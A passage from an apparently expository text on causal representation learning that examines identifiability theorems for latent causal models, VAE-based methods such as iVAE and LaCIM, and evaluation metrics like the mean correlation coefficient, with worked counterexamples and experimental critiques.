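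Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, study linear influences and Gaussian noise. In domain e, each factor is

zᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼᵢ(e) zⱼ + nᵢ

where the sum runs over the causes of zᵢ. The weights can differ between domains, and so can the means and variances of the noises. The mixing function f is the same everywhere. They describe three ambiguities, which they call permutation, scaling and transitivity.

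Permutation and scaling ambiguities also arise when the factors are independent. If the learner measures coldness in tenths of a degree, z₁ becomes ten times larger and its weight in the equation for snow depth ten times smaller, but the arrow from coldness to snow depth remains. Because the factors can be numbered in any order, the learner can avoid searching for a graph without cycles by deciding in advance that factor 1 may cause factor 2 but not the reverse. Fitting the model then determines that factor 1 is coldness.

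Transitivity, the ambiguity that arose between content and style in the previous section, is more serious. If z₂ = z₁ + n₂ in every domain, another model can use n₂ as its second factor and add z₁ back in the mixing function. That model has no causal arrow, and its second factor is the effect of the wind instead of the depth of the snow.

A mixing function shared by all domains cannot absorb all of an influence that changes between them. If the weight λ is 0, 1 and 2 in three domains, the function would have to add 0, z₁ and 2z₁ respectively, so it would no longer be the same in every domain. But it can still absorb a constant part. Replacing the snow depth z₂ with z₂ − z₁ changes the weights to −1, 0 and 1, and the new mixing function adds z₁ back in every domain.

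Liu and colleagues exclude this by assuming a reference condition, e = 0, in which all the weights are zero. Subtracting bz₁ from z₂ would give a weight of −b in that condition. Their example is a drug that blocks the interaction between two proteins. They add that the data need not include the reference condition, because the assumption restricts the functions λ(e) as a whole. This may be reasonable if e is a continuous quantity such as a dose. If e only numbers the domains, the weight in an unobserved domain has no effect on the data, so the assumption excludes nothing.

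According to the paper's theorem, the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. The theorem requires 2n + 1 domains in which the noise distributions differ enough, and the factors must meet a similar diversity condition. Because the factors' log-density contains products such as z₁z₂, five factors that all influence one another have 20 statistics instead of 10, so they need 21 domains.

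Once a learner has the factors, it can search for the causal graph with methods designed for observed variables. Conditional independence generally leaves some arrows undirected, and with only two factors it cannot tell whether coldness causes snow or snow causes coldness. Liu and colleagues determine the directions by assuming that the mechanisms change independently. Suppose both noises have variance 1 and the weight λ from coldness to snow rises from 1 to 2. In the true direction, only the mechanism for snow has changed. In the reverse direction, the variance of the snow depth rises from 2 to 5 and the weight from snow to coldness falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so two mechanisms have changed together.

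### Polynomial and general additive noise models

*Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models Through the Lens of Change* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the weighted sums with polynomials and adds observation noise. The latent noises can follow any of several two-parameter exponential families, including the Gaussian, gamma and beta. The number of domains required falls to 2n + 1 for n factors, or 11 for five, because the proof uses the noises and no longer needs a separate diversity condition on the factors.

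With polynomials, a single constant coefficient is enough to prevent full recovery. In the model

z₂ = a(e)z₁ + bz₁² + n₂

the mixing function can absorb bz₁², even though the influence of z₁ as a whole changes with a(e).

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, drop the restriction to polynomials. Their model is

zᵢ = gᵢᵉ(causes of zᵢ) + nᵢ, x = f(z)

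The function gᵢᵉ may be a neural network and may change with the domain. There is no observation noise. The latent noises are independent within a domain, and each follows an exponential family with two statistics. Theorem 3.1 makes three assumptions:

- The mixing function f is smooth and invertible.
- The noises satisfy the diversity condition, with 2n + 1 domains.
- For each factor zᵢ there is a domain in which none of its causes affects it, so that ∂gᵢᵉ/∂zⱼ = 0 for every cause zⱼ.

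The conclusion is that each true factor equals a learned one up to scale and shift. If each factor also passes through an unknown invertible function after its noise is added, the claim is that each factor is recovered up to such a function.

In the first of the proof's two stages, Liu and colleagues apply the method for independent factors to the noises. Each factor adds its own noise exactly once, so the map from noises to factors preserves volume. They then compare the domains' log-densities and conclude that the noises are identifiable up to order, scale and shift.

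The second stage moves from noises to factors. The true and rival mixing functions are both the same in every domain, so one function Φ, also the same in every domain, relates the learned factors to the true ones. For two factors, after matching their order, the derivatives satisfy

s₁ ∂g₂ᵉ/∂z₁ = J + s₂ ∂ĝ₂ᵉ/∂ẑ₁

where s₁ and s₂ are the scales, ĝ₂ᵉ is the rival's influence function, and J measures how much of ẑ₁ the function Φ mixes into z₂. In a domain where the influence is zero in both models, this equation gives J = 0. As J does not depend on the domain, Φ then leaves the two factors separate everywhere.

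Under this theory, a change in one factor's influence on another helps identification only if the influence disappears completely in some domain. Changing its strength or shape is not enough. For example, in the model z₂ = a(e) sin z₁ + z₁ + n₂, the term z₁ remains for every value of a(e), and the mixing function can absorb it.

Theorem 3.6 is a partial result for cases in which only some influences stop. It applies to each factor separately, and a factor without causes meets the third assumption automatically. Suppose that coldness affects snow depth, which affects how much grass is visible. If snow depth stops affecting visible grass in some domain but coldness never stops affecting snow depth, then by the theorem coldness and visible grass are identifiable but snow depth is not. A factor can be identifiable even when its cause is not because, by the first-stage result, the noises are always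 identifiable and contain all the information about the factors.

### Gaps in the proofs

The first stage does not account for how the noise values behind a picture depend on the domain. If a scene has coldness 1 and snow depth 2, then n₂ is 2 in a domain where λ = 0, but 1 in a domain where λ = 1. Subtracting the picture's log-densities in the two domains therefore compares the statistics of different noise values, which do not combine into a single term as they do for independent factors. The step is valid only if all 2n + 1 domains have the same causal functions.

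A two-factor example shows that the gap affects the conclusion. In the reference domain, let coldness and snow depth be independent Gaussians with variance 1. In another domain, let both noises have variance 1 and let λ = 1. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

| | Reference domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|
| True model | z₁ has variance 1; z₂ = n₂, with variance 1 | z₁ has variance 1; z₂ = z₁ + n₂, noise variance 1 |
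| Rotated model | z₁′ has variance 1; z₂′ = n₂′, with variance 1 | z₁′ has variance 2.5; z₂′ = 0.2z₁′ + n₂′, noise variance 0.4 |

The rotated model gives the same pictures and has the same form as the true one, and its influence also vanishes in the reference domain. But both of its factors mix coldness with snow depth. Adding more domains does not help, because any two Gaussian variables can be written as a linear influence plus independent noise. The linear theorem therefore does not hold as stated, and neither do the other two, since they cover linear Gaussian models as a special case.

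The 2026 theorem has a second gap, which does not depend on Gaussian noise. The theorem requires each influence to stop in some domain, but the learner need not know which, and Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that require known intervention targets. With weights of 0, 1 and 2, the influence stops in the first domain. After the mixing function absorbs z₁, the weights are −1, 0 and 1, and the influence stops in the second. Both models satisfy the third assumption, so the data cannot determine which second factor is correct. The same problem arises with nonlinear influences, because the mixing function can absorb the influence function of any one domain. In the proof, Liu and colleagues argue that the alternative model's influence must vanish in the same domain as the true one, but Φ can cancel an influence that does not vanish there.

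Part of the linear result still holds. Liu and colleagues also compare the densities of the factors, which is valid because f is the same in every domain. This recovers Gaussian factors up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift. If the learner also knows two domains in which no factor influences another, and the factors' variances change by different ratios between them, the only remaining ambiguity is the factors' order and scale. For nonlinear influences, 2n + 1 domains known to have no influences would be enough if the noises differ sufficiently between them. The factors are independent in those domains, so the earlier theorem identifies them and the mixing function, and the learner can then recover the mechanisms from the other domains. Both results require much more than a single domain in which each influence stops.

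### What the experiments show

These papers use variational autoencoders with a causal model of the factors. In simulations with two factors, Liu and colleagues generated 1,000 observations in each of 10 to 50 domains. They drew the noise means from −2 to 2, the variances from 0.01 to 3 and the weights from 0.1 to 2, then passed the factors through a random neural network. The average correlation between true and learned factors was about 0.96 for every number of domains. The expected correlation would have been about 0.87 if the learned mixing function had absorbed the average weight of 1.05, so the fits were better than the transitivity problem would suggest.

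However, the reference condition cannot explain this success, because no weight in the simulated domains was zero and the results barely changed with the strength of the penalty that pushed the weights towards zero at e = 0. Liu and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in later experiments. With three factors, replacing Gaussian noise with uniform, Laplace or gamma noise reduced the correlation from 0.95 to 0.82 or 0.83. They attribute this drop either to the Gaussian form of the fitted model or to a real lack of identifiability.

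The 2026 simulations use 50 domains and two to five factors, with influences such as λ sin z₁ and λ cos z₂. The weights λ are between 0.1 and 2 in size and can have either sign. When Liu and colleagues added a constant influence, so that z₂ also contained z₁ in every domain, recovery failed for the affected factor, which they take as support for their condition. But no influence stopped in any sampled domain in the successful runs either, so the condition does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The difference may come from training, because the objective penalizes causal connections and so favours models with weak influences, and the weights in the successful runs were centred on zero.

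Their image experiment uses pictures of a diamond, a triangle and a square in fixed positions. The diamond's colour affects the triangle's, which affects the square's. For the third experiment, they took recordings from six regions of one person's brain over 84 days, treated each day as a domain, and passed the six signals through a random nonlinear function. Because this mixing is artificial, the recovered factors can be checked against the real signals. The table gives average correlations for both experiments. The image averages are calculated from the published correlations for each factor. The last column counts errors in the graph relative to known anatomical connections.

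| Fitted model | Correlation, images | Correlation, brain signals | Graph errors, brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 0.76 | – | – |
| iVAE | 0.81 | – | – |
| Linear influences | – | 0.965 | 5.0 |
| Polynomial influences | 0.88 | 0.977 | 5.5 |
| Neural-network influences | 0.92 | 0.981 | 4.75 |

Modelling the causal relations clearly improves recovery of the colours. The evidence about the brain graph is much weaker. A graph that connects every pair of the six regions has 15 edges and made 9 errors, which implies that the anatomical reference has six edges. A graph with no edges would therefore make 6 errors, only slightly worse than the fitted models. It is also unlikely that all influences between the regions stopped on any of the 84 days. Liu and colleagues suggest that approximately satisfying their condition may be enough in practice.

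Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the positions of people's joints during 15 activities. Changing one learned factor moved the joints from shoulder to wrist, while changing another moved only the wrist. They interpret this as a causal relation from shoulder to wrist. Because the true factors are unknown, the result shows only that the learned relations are anatomically plausible.

### Allowing any dependence among the factors

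In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose invariant causal representation learning, which lets the factors follow a joint exponential-family distribution without explicitly modeling the influences between them. The distribution's statistics can involve several factors at once, and its natural parameters depend on both the domain and the label.

Using the label in this way makes independence especially implausible, because independent causes of a label generally become dependent once the label is fixed. For example, if an animal's height and build both affect its weight, then among animals of equal weight, the taller ones must be slimmer. Lu and colleagues also allow the label to cause some of the factors, which LaCIM does not, but they assume that there are no hidden confounders.

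Their aim is to predict the label y from its direct causes, and a small example shows why. Let

y = z₁ + n_y, z₂ = y + n₂

so that z₁ is a cause of the label and z₂ an effect. If n_y and n₂ both have variance 1, the best linear prediction is 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. If the variance of n₂ rises to 9 in a new domain, it becomes 0.9z₁ + 0.1z₂. The best prediction from z₁ alone is z₁ in both domains.

The method first learns the factors and then searches for the label's direct causes. The search relies on the assumption that, given all the direct causes, the domain provides no further information about the label. In the example, this holds for z₁ as long as the variance of n_y stays the same, but not for z₂. Finally, the method fits a predictor to the selected factors. Lu and colleagues point out that this separates learning a representation from learning a classifier, which invariant risk minimization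 has to do together.

Without the assumption that the factors are independent, their joint distribution has more statistics, and each extra statistic requires another domain or another combination of domain and label. Ten Gaussian factors have 20 statistics if they are independent but 65 if all their covariances can change. The normalizing constant also becomes an integral over all the factors together, which seldom has a simple formula.

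The main drawback of allowing dependence among the factors is that they become harder to separate. With independent factors, every statistic depends on one factor, and the proof uses this to show that a learned factor cannot vary with two true ones. That argument fails for a statistic such as z₁z₂, which depends on two factors. If the means and covariances of Gaussian factors can change freely, any invertible linear mixture of the factors is also Gaussian and fits equally well, however many domains there are. Lu and colleagues claim recovery up to simple transformations, but recovering individual factors this way requires some restriction on the statistics that combine factors. The restriction also matters for the search for the label's causes, because if every learned factor mixes a cause of the label with an effect, no proper subset of the learned factors isolates the causes.

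### Other assumptions that can replace the exponential family

One alternative is to restrict how many mechanisms change at once. In 2023 Simon Buchholz and colleagues studied Gaussian factors with linear influences and a general nonlinear mixing function, as in the weight-variant model. They proved that the factors are identifiable if the data include an undisturbed domain and, for each factor, a domain in which an intervention cuts that factor off from its causes and affects no other mechanism. The learner does not need to know which factor each intervention targets. Limiting a change to one mechanism can exclude the rotated model in the table above, because both of its mechanisms change between the two domains, while only the mechanism for snow depth changes in the true model.

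Other researchers assume linear mixing and non-Gaussian noise. Linear ICA can then recover the noises within each domain, because rotating independent non-Gaussian variables generally makes them dependent. These assumptions replace the exponential family and its diversity condition, but the transitivity problem remains. Many linear models also require each factor to have at least two pure children, observed variables that depend on that factor alone, which solves the problem. If the mixing function absorbed the influence of coldness on snow depth, the pure children of snow depth would no longer be pure, because they would also depend directly on coldness. Requiring pure children is natural for a questionnaire in which each question measures one trait, but not for pixels.

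MD-LiNA, which Yan Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this approach to several domains that share a causal graph among the factors of interest. It first locates the factors and estimates how the observed variables depend on them, then combines the domains to estimate the shared graph. Additional domains therefore provide more data about this graph even if they do not differ in the ways that iVAE requires.

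Nils Sturma, Chandler Squires, Mathias Drton and Caroline Uhler (2023) consider domains that measure different things, for example when one laboratory photographs cells and another measures gene activity in different cells. Each domain has its own linear mixing, and only some of the factors are shared by all domains. The method recovers the noises in each domain and matches them across domains by the shapes of their distributions, so these shapes must differ from factor to factor. The joint distribution and the graph of the shared factors are identifiable if there are enough observed variables that depend on only one of the shared factors.

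Without pure children or interventions on single factors, some mixing may be unavoidable. Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis showed in 2024 that, for linear models whose mechanisms can change in general ways across domains, the causal graph is fully identifiable but the factors are not. A factor can remain mixed with one of its causes if that cause also directly affects everything the factor affects. In the two-factor model, snow depth (z₂) can remain mixed with coldness (z₁) because snow depth has no effects of its own, so z₂ + bz₁ is as valid a second factor as z₂. The arrow from coldness to snow depth is still identifiable.

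Similar ambiguity remains when there is only one domain. Ryan Welch, Jiaqi Zhang and Caroline Uhler (2024) assume linear mixing and nonlinear influences among the factors with additive Gaussian noise, using the nonlinearity in place of differences between domains. They prove that the factors are identifiable up to transformations that respect the layers of the causal graph, and that no finer identification is possible under these assumptions. This recovers a partial causal order rather than separate factors. As in the snow example, a factor can stay mixed with its causes, because adding a multiple of coldness to snow depth gives another model of the same kind.

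For nonlinear mixing, Kun Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that the mechanisms change in sufficiently varied ways and prefer the sparsest graph. They recover an undirected graph that links each cause to its effects and also links any two causes of the same effect. Ignavier Ng and colleagues (2025) recover the full directed graph under a general mixing function and identify the factors up to limited ambiguities. They assume nonlinear causal models, such as additive Gaussian noise models, and state the required diversity in terms of derivatives of the log-densities up to third order. Liu and colleagues note that this approach does not need an exponential family for the noise but typically needs more domains than theirs. Their own method needs fewer domains only if their theorem can be repaired without adding more.

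## Fitting the model and testing whether the factors were recovered

From a finite set of pictures, a learner can only estimate the mixing function, the distribution of the factors in each domain, and the factors behind each picture. iVAE, LaCIM and most later methods estimate them with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published in 2014.

### The variational autoencoder with several domains

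A good model gives the observed pictures a high probability density p(x | e), which is an integral over all possible settings of the factors. When f is a neural network, this integral has no formula. Estimating it by averaging over randomly drawn factors doesn't work either, because almost none of them produce a scene that resembles a particular picture.

A VAE therefore adds a second network, the encoder, which takes a picture and outputs a distribution q(z | x, e) over the factors that may lie behind it. This is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each factor. The network for f is the decoder. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the left side of

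E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x, e) ‖ p(z | e)) ≤ log p(x | e)

Here p(x | z) is the noise distribution centred on f(z), and the expectation measures how well the decoder reproduces the picture from factors drawn from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. In the ELBO it penalizes an encoder whose output is far from the prior, the domain's distribution of factors. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence of q from the true posterior p(z | x, e), so the bound is exact if q equals that posterior.

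The prior and the encoder depend on the domain index. The decoder receives only the factors, so all domains share the mixing function f, as the model assumes. If the decoder also received the index, it could use a different mixing function in each domain, and comparing domains would no longer identify the factors.

### LaCIM's objective

LaCIM has to fit the labels as well as the pictures, but it needs an encoder that works without labels, because new pictures do not have any. Sun and colleagues solve this with Bayes' rule. Since the label depends only on S, the encoder for a labelled picture can be

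q(s, z | x, y, e) = q(s, z | x, e) p(y | s) / q(y | x, e)

where q(y | x, e) is the average of p(y | s) over the encoder's distribution of S. Substituting this into the ELBO gives their equation 4, which with the sign reversed is

log q(y | x, e) + E_q[ (p(y | s) / q(y | x, e)) · log( p(x | s, z) p(s, z | e) / q(s, z | x, e) ) ]

The expectation is over q(s, z | x, e). The term before it is the usual objective for a classifier. The expectation contains the ordinary ELBO for pictures, with more weight on values of S that agree with the label. Suppose the encoder gives equal probability to two values of S, and the label "dog" has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. If the label is "dog", then q(y | x, e) = 0.5, and the two values have weights of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Training sums the objective over all domains, which share p(x | s, z) and p(y | s) but have their own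 priors.

In the experiments on brain scans and on photographs of cats and dogs, the prior in each domain is a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix. This makes S and Z independent within a domain, so the fitted model lacks the hidden confounder that distinguishes LaCIM from simpler models. This independence assumption poorly matches the photographs, because animal and background are related within most domains.

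### Predicting in a new domain

The encoder is of limited use for a picture from a new domain, because it requires the index of a training domain and reflects that domain's prior. Sun and colleagues instead search for the factors that best explain the picture under the shared decoder, and then predict the label from p(y | s). They print the search as

max over s, z of log p(x | s, z) + λ_s‖s‖² + λ_z‖z‖²

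with positive λ_s and λ_z, and explain that the added terms keep the factors at a reasonable scale. But in a maximization, these terms reward large factors. Take a single pixel x = s + ε with noise variance 1, an observed value of 2 and λ_s = 0.1. The likelihood alone is highest at s = 2. Adding the norm term moves the solution to 2.5, while subtracting it gives 1.67. With λ_s above 0.5, the printed expression has no maximum at all.

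The sign is probably a misprint. The appendix to the 2020 version describes the same search without norm terms, using the Adam optimizer with a weight decay of 0.0002, which pulls the factors towards zero. Sun and colleagues start from samples from the training domains' encoders and take 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.002. An Adam step changes each factor by roughly the learning rate, so 50 steps can change it by only about 0.1. If the factors have a standard deviation near 1, the result stays close to its starting point and still depends on the training domains' priors, which the search is meant to prevent. Sun and colleagues chose 50 steps to save time, although test accuracy on one run with coloured digits was still rising with further steps. Their main text instead describes starting from the best of several draws from a standard Gaussian.

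Subtracting the norm terms is equivalent to assuming independent Gaussian priors with variance 1/(2λ). In the two-pixel example from the section on causes and context, maximizing the likelihood alone gives the estimate x₁. When the noise variance is 1, the average squared error of this estimate is also 1, which is no better than always guessing the mean. With λ_s = 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5x₁, the prediction for independent factors, and the error falls to 0.5. A weight decay of 0.0002 corresponds to a prior with variance 5,000, which is too weak to have much effect.

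### Why a good fit can have the wrong factors

The theorem applies to a fitted VAE only under the conditions that Willetts and Paige list. One of them, that the encoder can represent the true posterior, is easy to overlook. Consider two pixels

x₁ = z₁ + ε₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ + ε₂

where the noises have variance 1 and the learner knows this. The factors are independent Gaussians with variances (1, 1) in one domain and (1, 4) in another, so two domains are enough to identify them. Given a picture, however, the two factors are negatively correlated, because a larger z₁ leaves less of x₂ for z₂ to explain. An encoder with a separate variance for each factor cannot express this correlation.

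The table compares the true model with one whose factors are rotated by 32 degrees, so that the first factor is 0.85z₁ + 0.53z₂. It shows how far the best possible ELBO for each model falls below the true log-likelihood, on average per picture.

| Model | Variances (1, 1) | Variances (1, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Rotated factors | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The rotated model doesn't fit the second domain exactly, but its factors are uncorrelated given the picture, so the encoder can represent its posterior. The ELBO is therefore higher for the wrong factors, and more data would not change this. An encoder that can represent correlations between factors removes the problem here. A larger difference between the domains also helps, because it makes the rotated model fit worse.

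Training may also fail to find the global optimum. A common failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution for a factor equals the prior for every picture and the decoder ignores the factor. The KL penalty for that factor is then zero. Collapse often begins early in training, when the decoder has not yet learned to use a factor, so encoding it adds a penalty without improving the reconstruction. Gradually increasing the weight of the KL term can prevent this.

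Collapse can also be the optimum if the assumed noise is too large. Suppose a factor with variance 1 changes the brightness of 100 pixels by 0.05 each, and each pixel has noise with variance 1. Along the direction in which the factor moves the picture, the total variance is 1 + 100 × 0.05² = 1.25. In a linear model fitted with the correct noise variance, the factor accounts for 0.25 of this. If the noise variance is instead fixed at 1.5, the noise alone already exceeds the total variance in that direction, so the best fit sets the factor's effect to zero.

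When a factor collapses, its average KL term is near zero, the encoder's mean for it hardly differs between pictures, and changing it doesn't affect the decoder's output. The encoder's means must be compared within a domain, because the prior mean changes between domains and can make a collapsed factor appear active. In LaCIM, the collapse of Z is particularly harmful because S must then represent the background for the decoder to reproduce the picture.

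### The mean correlation coefficient

With synthetic data the true factors are available, and researchers usually compare them with the learned ones by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). As *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the absolute correlation between every true factor and every learned factor.
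2. Match each true factor to a different learned factor so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible.
3. Average the correlations of the matched pairs.

Suppose the true factors are independent with variance 1, and the learned factors are ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + 2z₂. The absolute correlations are

| | ẑ₁ | ẑ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| z₂ | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The best matching pairs z₁ with ẑ₁ and z₂ with ẑ₂, so the MCC is 0.89, even though a fifth of the variance of each learned factor comes from the wrong true factor. The lower end of the scale is also misleading, because rotating two such factors by 45 degrees blends them completely but still gives an MCC of 0.71, the lowest value any rotation can give.

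The recovery score also depends on which correlation is used. If z is Gaussian with mean zero and the learned factor is z³, the factor is recovered perfectly up to a component-wise transformation, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.77. Spearman's rank correlation is 1, because increasing transformations preserve ranks. If a theorem guarantees recovery of only z², both correlations with z are zero when the distribution of z is symmetric about zero.

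Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the MCC and other measures on learned factors that they constructed by hand, so that training could not affect the results. They found that blended factors score close to 1 when the true factors are strongly correlated. In the example above, if z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the same ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ have an MCC of 0.99 instead of 0.89, because a learned factor that contains some of the wrong true factor is still strongly correlated with the right one.

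The MCC can also be high even when factors are missing. Joshi and colleagues tested a version that averages only over matched pairs, so a representation that kept one factor and lost the rest scored 1. Counting each unmatched true factor as zero would correct this. The score can also be too low when several learned numbers together represent one factor. For instance, an angle may appear as a sine and a cosine, neither of which determines it alone. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more numbers, the score fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although the numbers together still determined every factor.

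With few samples, even random noise can score well, because the matching selects the largest chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the number of learned factors, m, was half the number of samples, n. They recommend caution whenever m/n is above about 0.1. But m/n is not a reliable guide by itself. It is also one half with 4,096 learned factors and 8,192 samples, yet their approximation for the noise score, which grows like √(2 log m / n), gives only about 0.05. It is safer to calculate the score of random noise with the same m and n and report it beside the result.

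R² is often reported alongside the MCC. It is the share of a true factor's variance that a regression on all the learned factors explains. It suits block identifiability, since blending factors within a group does not lower it. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* uses both measures, as does *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), which compares several methods, including iVAE, on synthetic data. However, *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) points out that R² measures how well a factor can be predicted, and that when factors cause one another, predicting a factor is different from identifying it. If snow depth is twice the coldness plus independent noise, and both coldness and the noise have variance 1, a representation that contains only coldness explains 80% of the variance in snow depth.

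The same difficulty affects tests of whether S contains any of the background. If dogs usually stand on grass, even a perfect S predicts grass. The test has to measure whether the learned S is informative about the background among animals with the same true S. Joshi and colleagues include T-MEX, a measure based on conditional independence tests, in their wider comparison.

### LaCIM on simulated data

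Sun and colleagues simulated five datasets, each with two factors in S, two in Z, a two-dimensional label and four-dimensional observations. Each dataset had five domains with 1,000 observations each. The table shows which of the average MCCs given earlier belong to S and which to Z. These values come from the 2020 version, which used 20 runs per dataset. The total number of observations is the same in every row.

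| Training data | S | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, without domain labels | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Three domains | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Five domains | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Domain labels clearly improved the scores. Across the five datasets, the average for Z ranged from 0.26 to 0.58 with pooled data and from 0.52 to 0.70 with three domains. With five domains, the average for Z was 0.71, but a complete blend of two independent factors would also score 0.71. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method separated individual factors, although well-separated but noisy estimates could also produce it.

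The simulation does not meet several of the theorem's conditions. The confounder is a continuous Gaussian variable, but the theorem allows it only finitely many values. The variance of the observation noise depends on the factors, so the deconvolution step does not apply. The mixing function uses units that change slope abruptly at zero, so it lacks the continuous derivatives the theorem requires. In the simplest case, with two factors per group and two statistics per factor, the theorem requires five domains, yet the score for S was as high with three domains as with five.

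The domain index may also have raised the scores directly. The mean of each component of the confounder is close to 10 in the first domain, 20 in the second, and so on up to 50, while its standard deviation within a domain is 1. The domain index alone would therefore have a correlation of about 0.99 with each component. The means of all four factors are linear functions of the confounder, so they move together across domains. LaCIM's encoder receives the domain index, but the encoder trained on pooled data does not. If the correlations were calculated over all domains together, some of LaCIM's advantage could come from the index alone. Calculating the MCC within each domain would remove this effect.

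### LaCIM on real data

Sun and colleagues also measured how well LaCIM predicts labels in a domain that differs from the training domains. Their 2021 results cover three datasets:

- NICO contains photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow. In most training domains, cats were more common than dogs on grass and dogs were always more common on snow. In the test domain, 80% of the animals on grass were dogs and 80% of those on snow were cats.
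- Colored MNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, which the model sorts into 0–4 and 5–9. In the two training domains the colour matched the label in 95% and 99% of images, and in the test domain in 10%.
- ADNI contains brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. The domains differ in age or in the level of tau, a protein associated with the disease.

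Among the comparison methods, ERM is ordinary training on the pooled data. DANN and MMD-AAE make the distributions of learned features similar across domains. DIVA is a VAE with separate latent variables for the domain, the label and the remaining variation. IRM is invariant risk minimization, and sVAE is LaCIM without the separation of S from Z. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

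| Method | NICO, 8 domains | NICO, 14 domains | Colored MNIST | ADNI, age | ADNI, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3 ± 2.8 | 59.3 ± 2.1 | 91.9 ± 0.9 | 62.1 ± 3.2 | 64.3 ± 1.0 |
| DANN | 58.9 ± 1.7 | 60.1 ± 2.6 | 84.8 ± 0.7 | 61.0 ± 1.5 | 65.2 ± 1.1 |
| MMD-AAE | 60.8 ± 3.4 | 64.8 ± 7.7 | 92.5 ± 0.8 | 60.3 ± 2.2 | 65.2 ± 1.5 |
| DIVA | 58.8 ± 3.4 | 58.1 ± 1.4 | 86.1 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 64.8 ± 0.8 |
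| IRM | 61.4 ± 3.8 | 62.8 ± 4.6 | 92.9 ± 1.2 | 62.2 ± 2.6 | 65.2 ± 1.1 |
| sVAE | 60.4 ± 2.1 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 93.6 ± 0.9 | 62.7 ± 2.5 | 66.6 ± 0.8 |
| LaCIM | 63.2 ± 1.7 | 66.4 ± 2.2 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 67.3 ± 0.9 |

LaCIM has the highest average in every column, but its lead is large compared with the spread between runs only on Colored MNIST. The published paper reports these figures as averages over ten runs. The 2020 version reports the same figures but gives the number of runs as ten in the table's caption and three in the text.

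The ADNI results are the least certain, because the test domains contain only 63 people for age and 74 for tau. Always answering "mild cognitive impairment" would be correct for about 55% of them. On average, LaCIM correctly classifies less than one more person per run than sVAE does, while the sampling error with so few people is about six percentage points.

Accuracy on a shifted domain is indirect evidence that a model has recovered the causal factors. With 14 domains on NICO, sVAE, which does not separate causes from context, gains 5.0 points over ordinary training, compared with 7.1 for LaCIM. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that used only colour would be right about 10% of the time in the test domain, so the ordinarily trained classifier, with 91.9% accuracy, was already using mostly the digits.

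In the original version of Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Sun and colleagues left out this step because they regard flipped labels as correlated with the digit but not caused by it. When they did test the original version, with an added penalty for differences between domains, their method's lead over IRM disappeared. The two methods' accuracies were 67.6% and 67.2% with two domains, and 69.5% and 69.4% with four.

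A more direct test used 120 pictures that combined the animal from one NICO photograph with the scene from another. LaCIM classified 55% of them correctly, and the other methods 49% to 50%. With so few pictures, random guessing would reach 55% or more about 16% of the time, so LaCIM's result is compatible with chance.

The models also fell far short of the theorem's conditions. S and Z had 32 dimensions each on Colored MNIST and 64 each on ADNI. If every factor has two statistics, the simple count requires 65 domains for Colored MNIST and 129 for ADNI, but each experiment had only two. Some dimensions may have collapsed, but two domains are too few even for one factor in each group. The exact result for class labels also limits S to one dimension with two classes and two dimensions with three. The accuracies may therefore be evidence for LaCIM's structure and training, but they do not test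 its identifiability theorem.

### Evidence from more realistic benchmarks

Photographs rarely come with known factors, so recent benchmarks use detailed simulations or controlled experiments. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides high-fidelity simulated images and videos, and evaluates methods built on different principles in scenes where their assumptions do not hold. Because the true number of factors is usually unknown in applications, the benchmark also uses a version of the MCC that allows extra learned factors and scores only those that best match the true ones. This helps compare models of different sizes, but the extra factors make chance matches more likely in small samples, and the score ignores the information in the unselected factors.

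Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge (2025) tested representative methods on a controlled optical experiment. They set the inputs themselves, so they knew the true factors, and they designed the system to satisfy the core assumptions of causal representation learning. None of the methods recovered the factors. Most also failed on a simpler synthetic version of the same system, so the complexity of real images cannot be the only reason for the failures.

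### A test protocol

Testing should begin with synthetic data that satisfy every assumption of the theorem, with domains that differ strongly and in separate ways. The tester can then compare the fitted model with the true one by holding the decoder and priors at their true values, training only an encoder, and calculating the ELBO on new data. If the true model has the higher ELBO, training stopped at a poor solution or the sample was too small. If the fitted model's ELBO is at least as high but its factors are wrong, the encoder may be too restrictive, as in the two-pixel example above, or the data may not determine the factors. The tester should calculate the MCC within each domain, R² for each group of factors, and the same scores for random noise.

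The next step is to violate one assumption at a time and check whether recovery fails in the way the theory predicts.

| Change to the synthetic data | Prediction |
|---|---|
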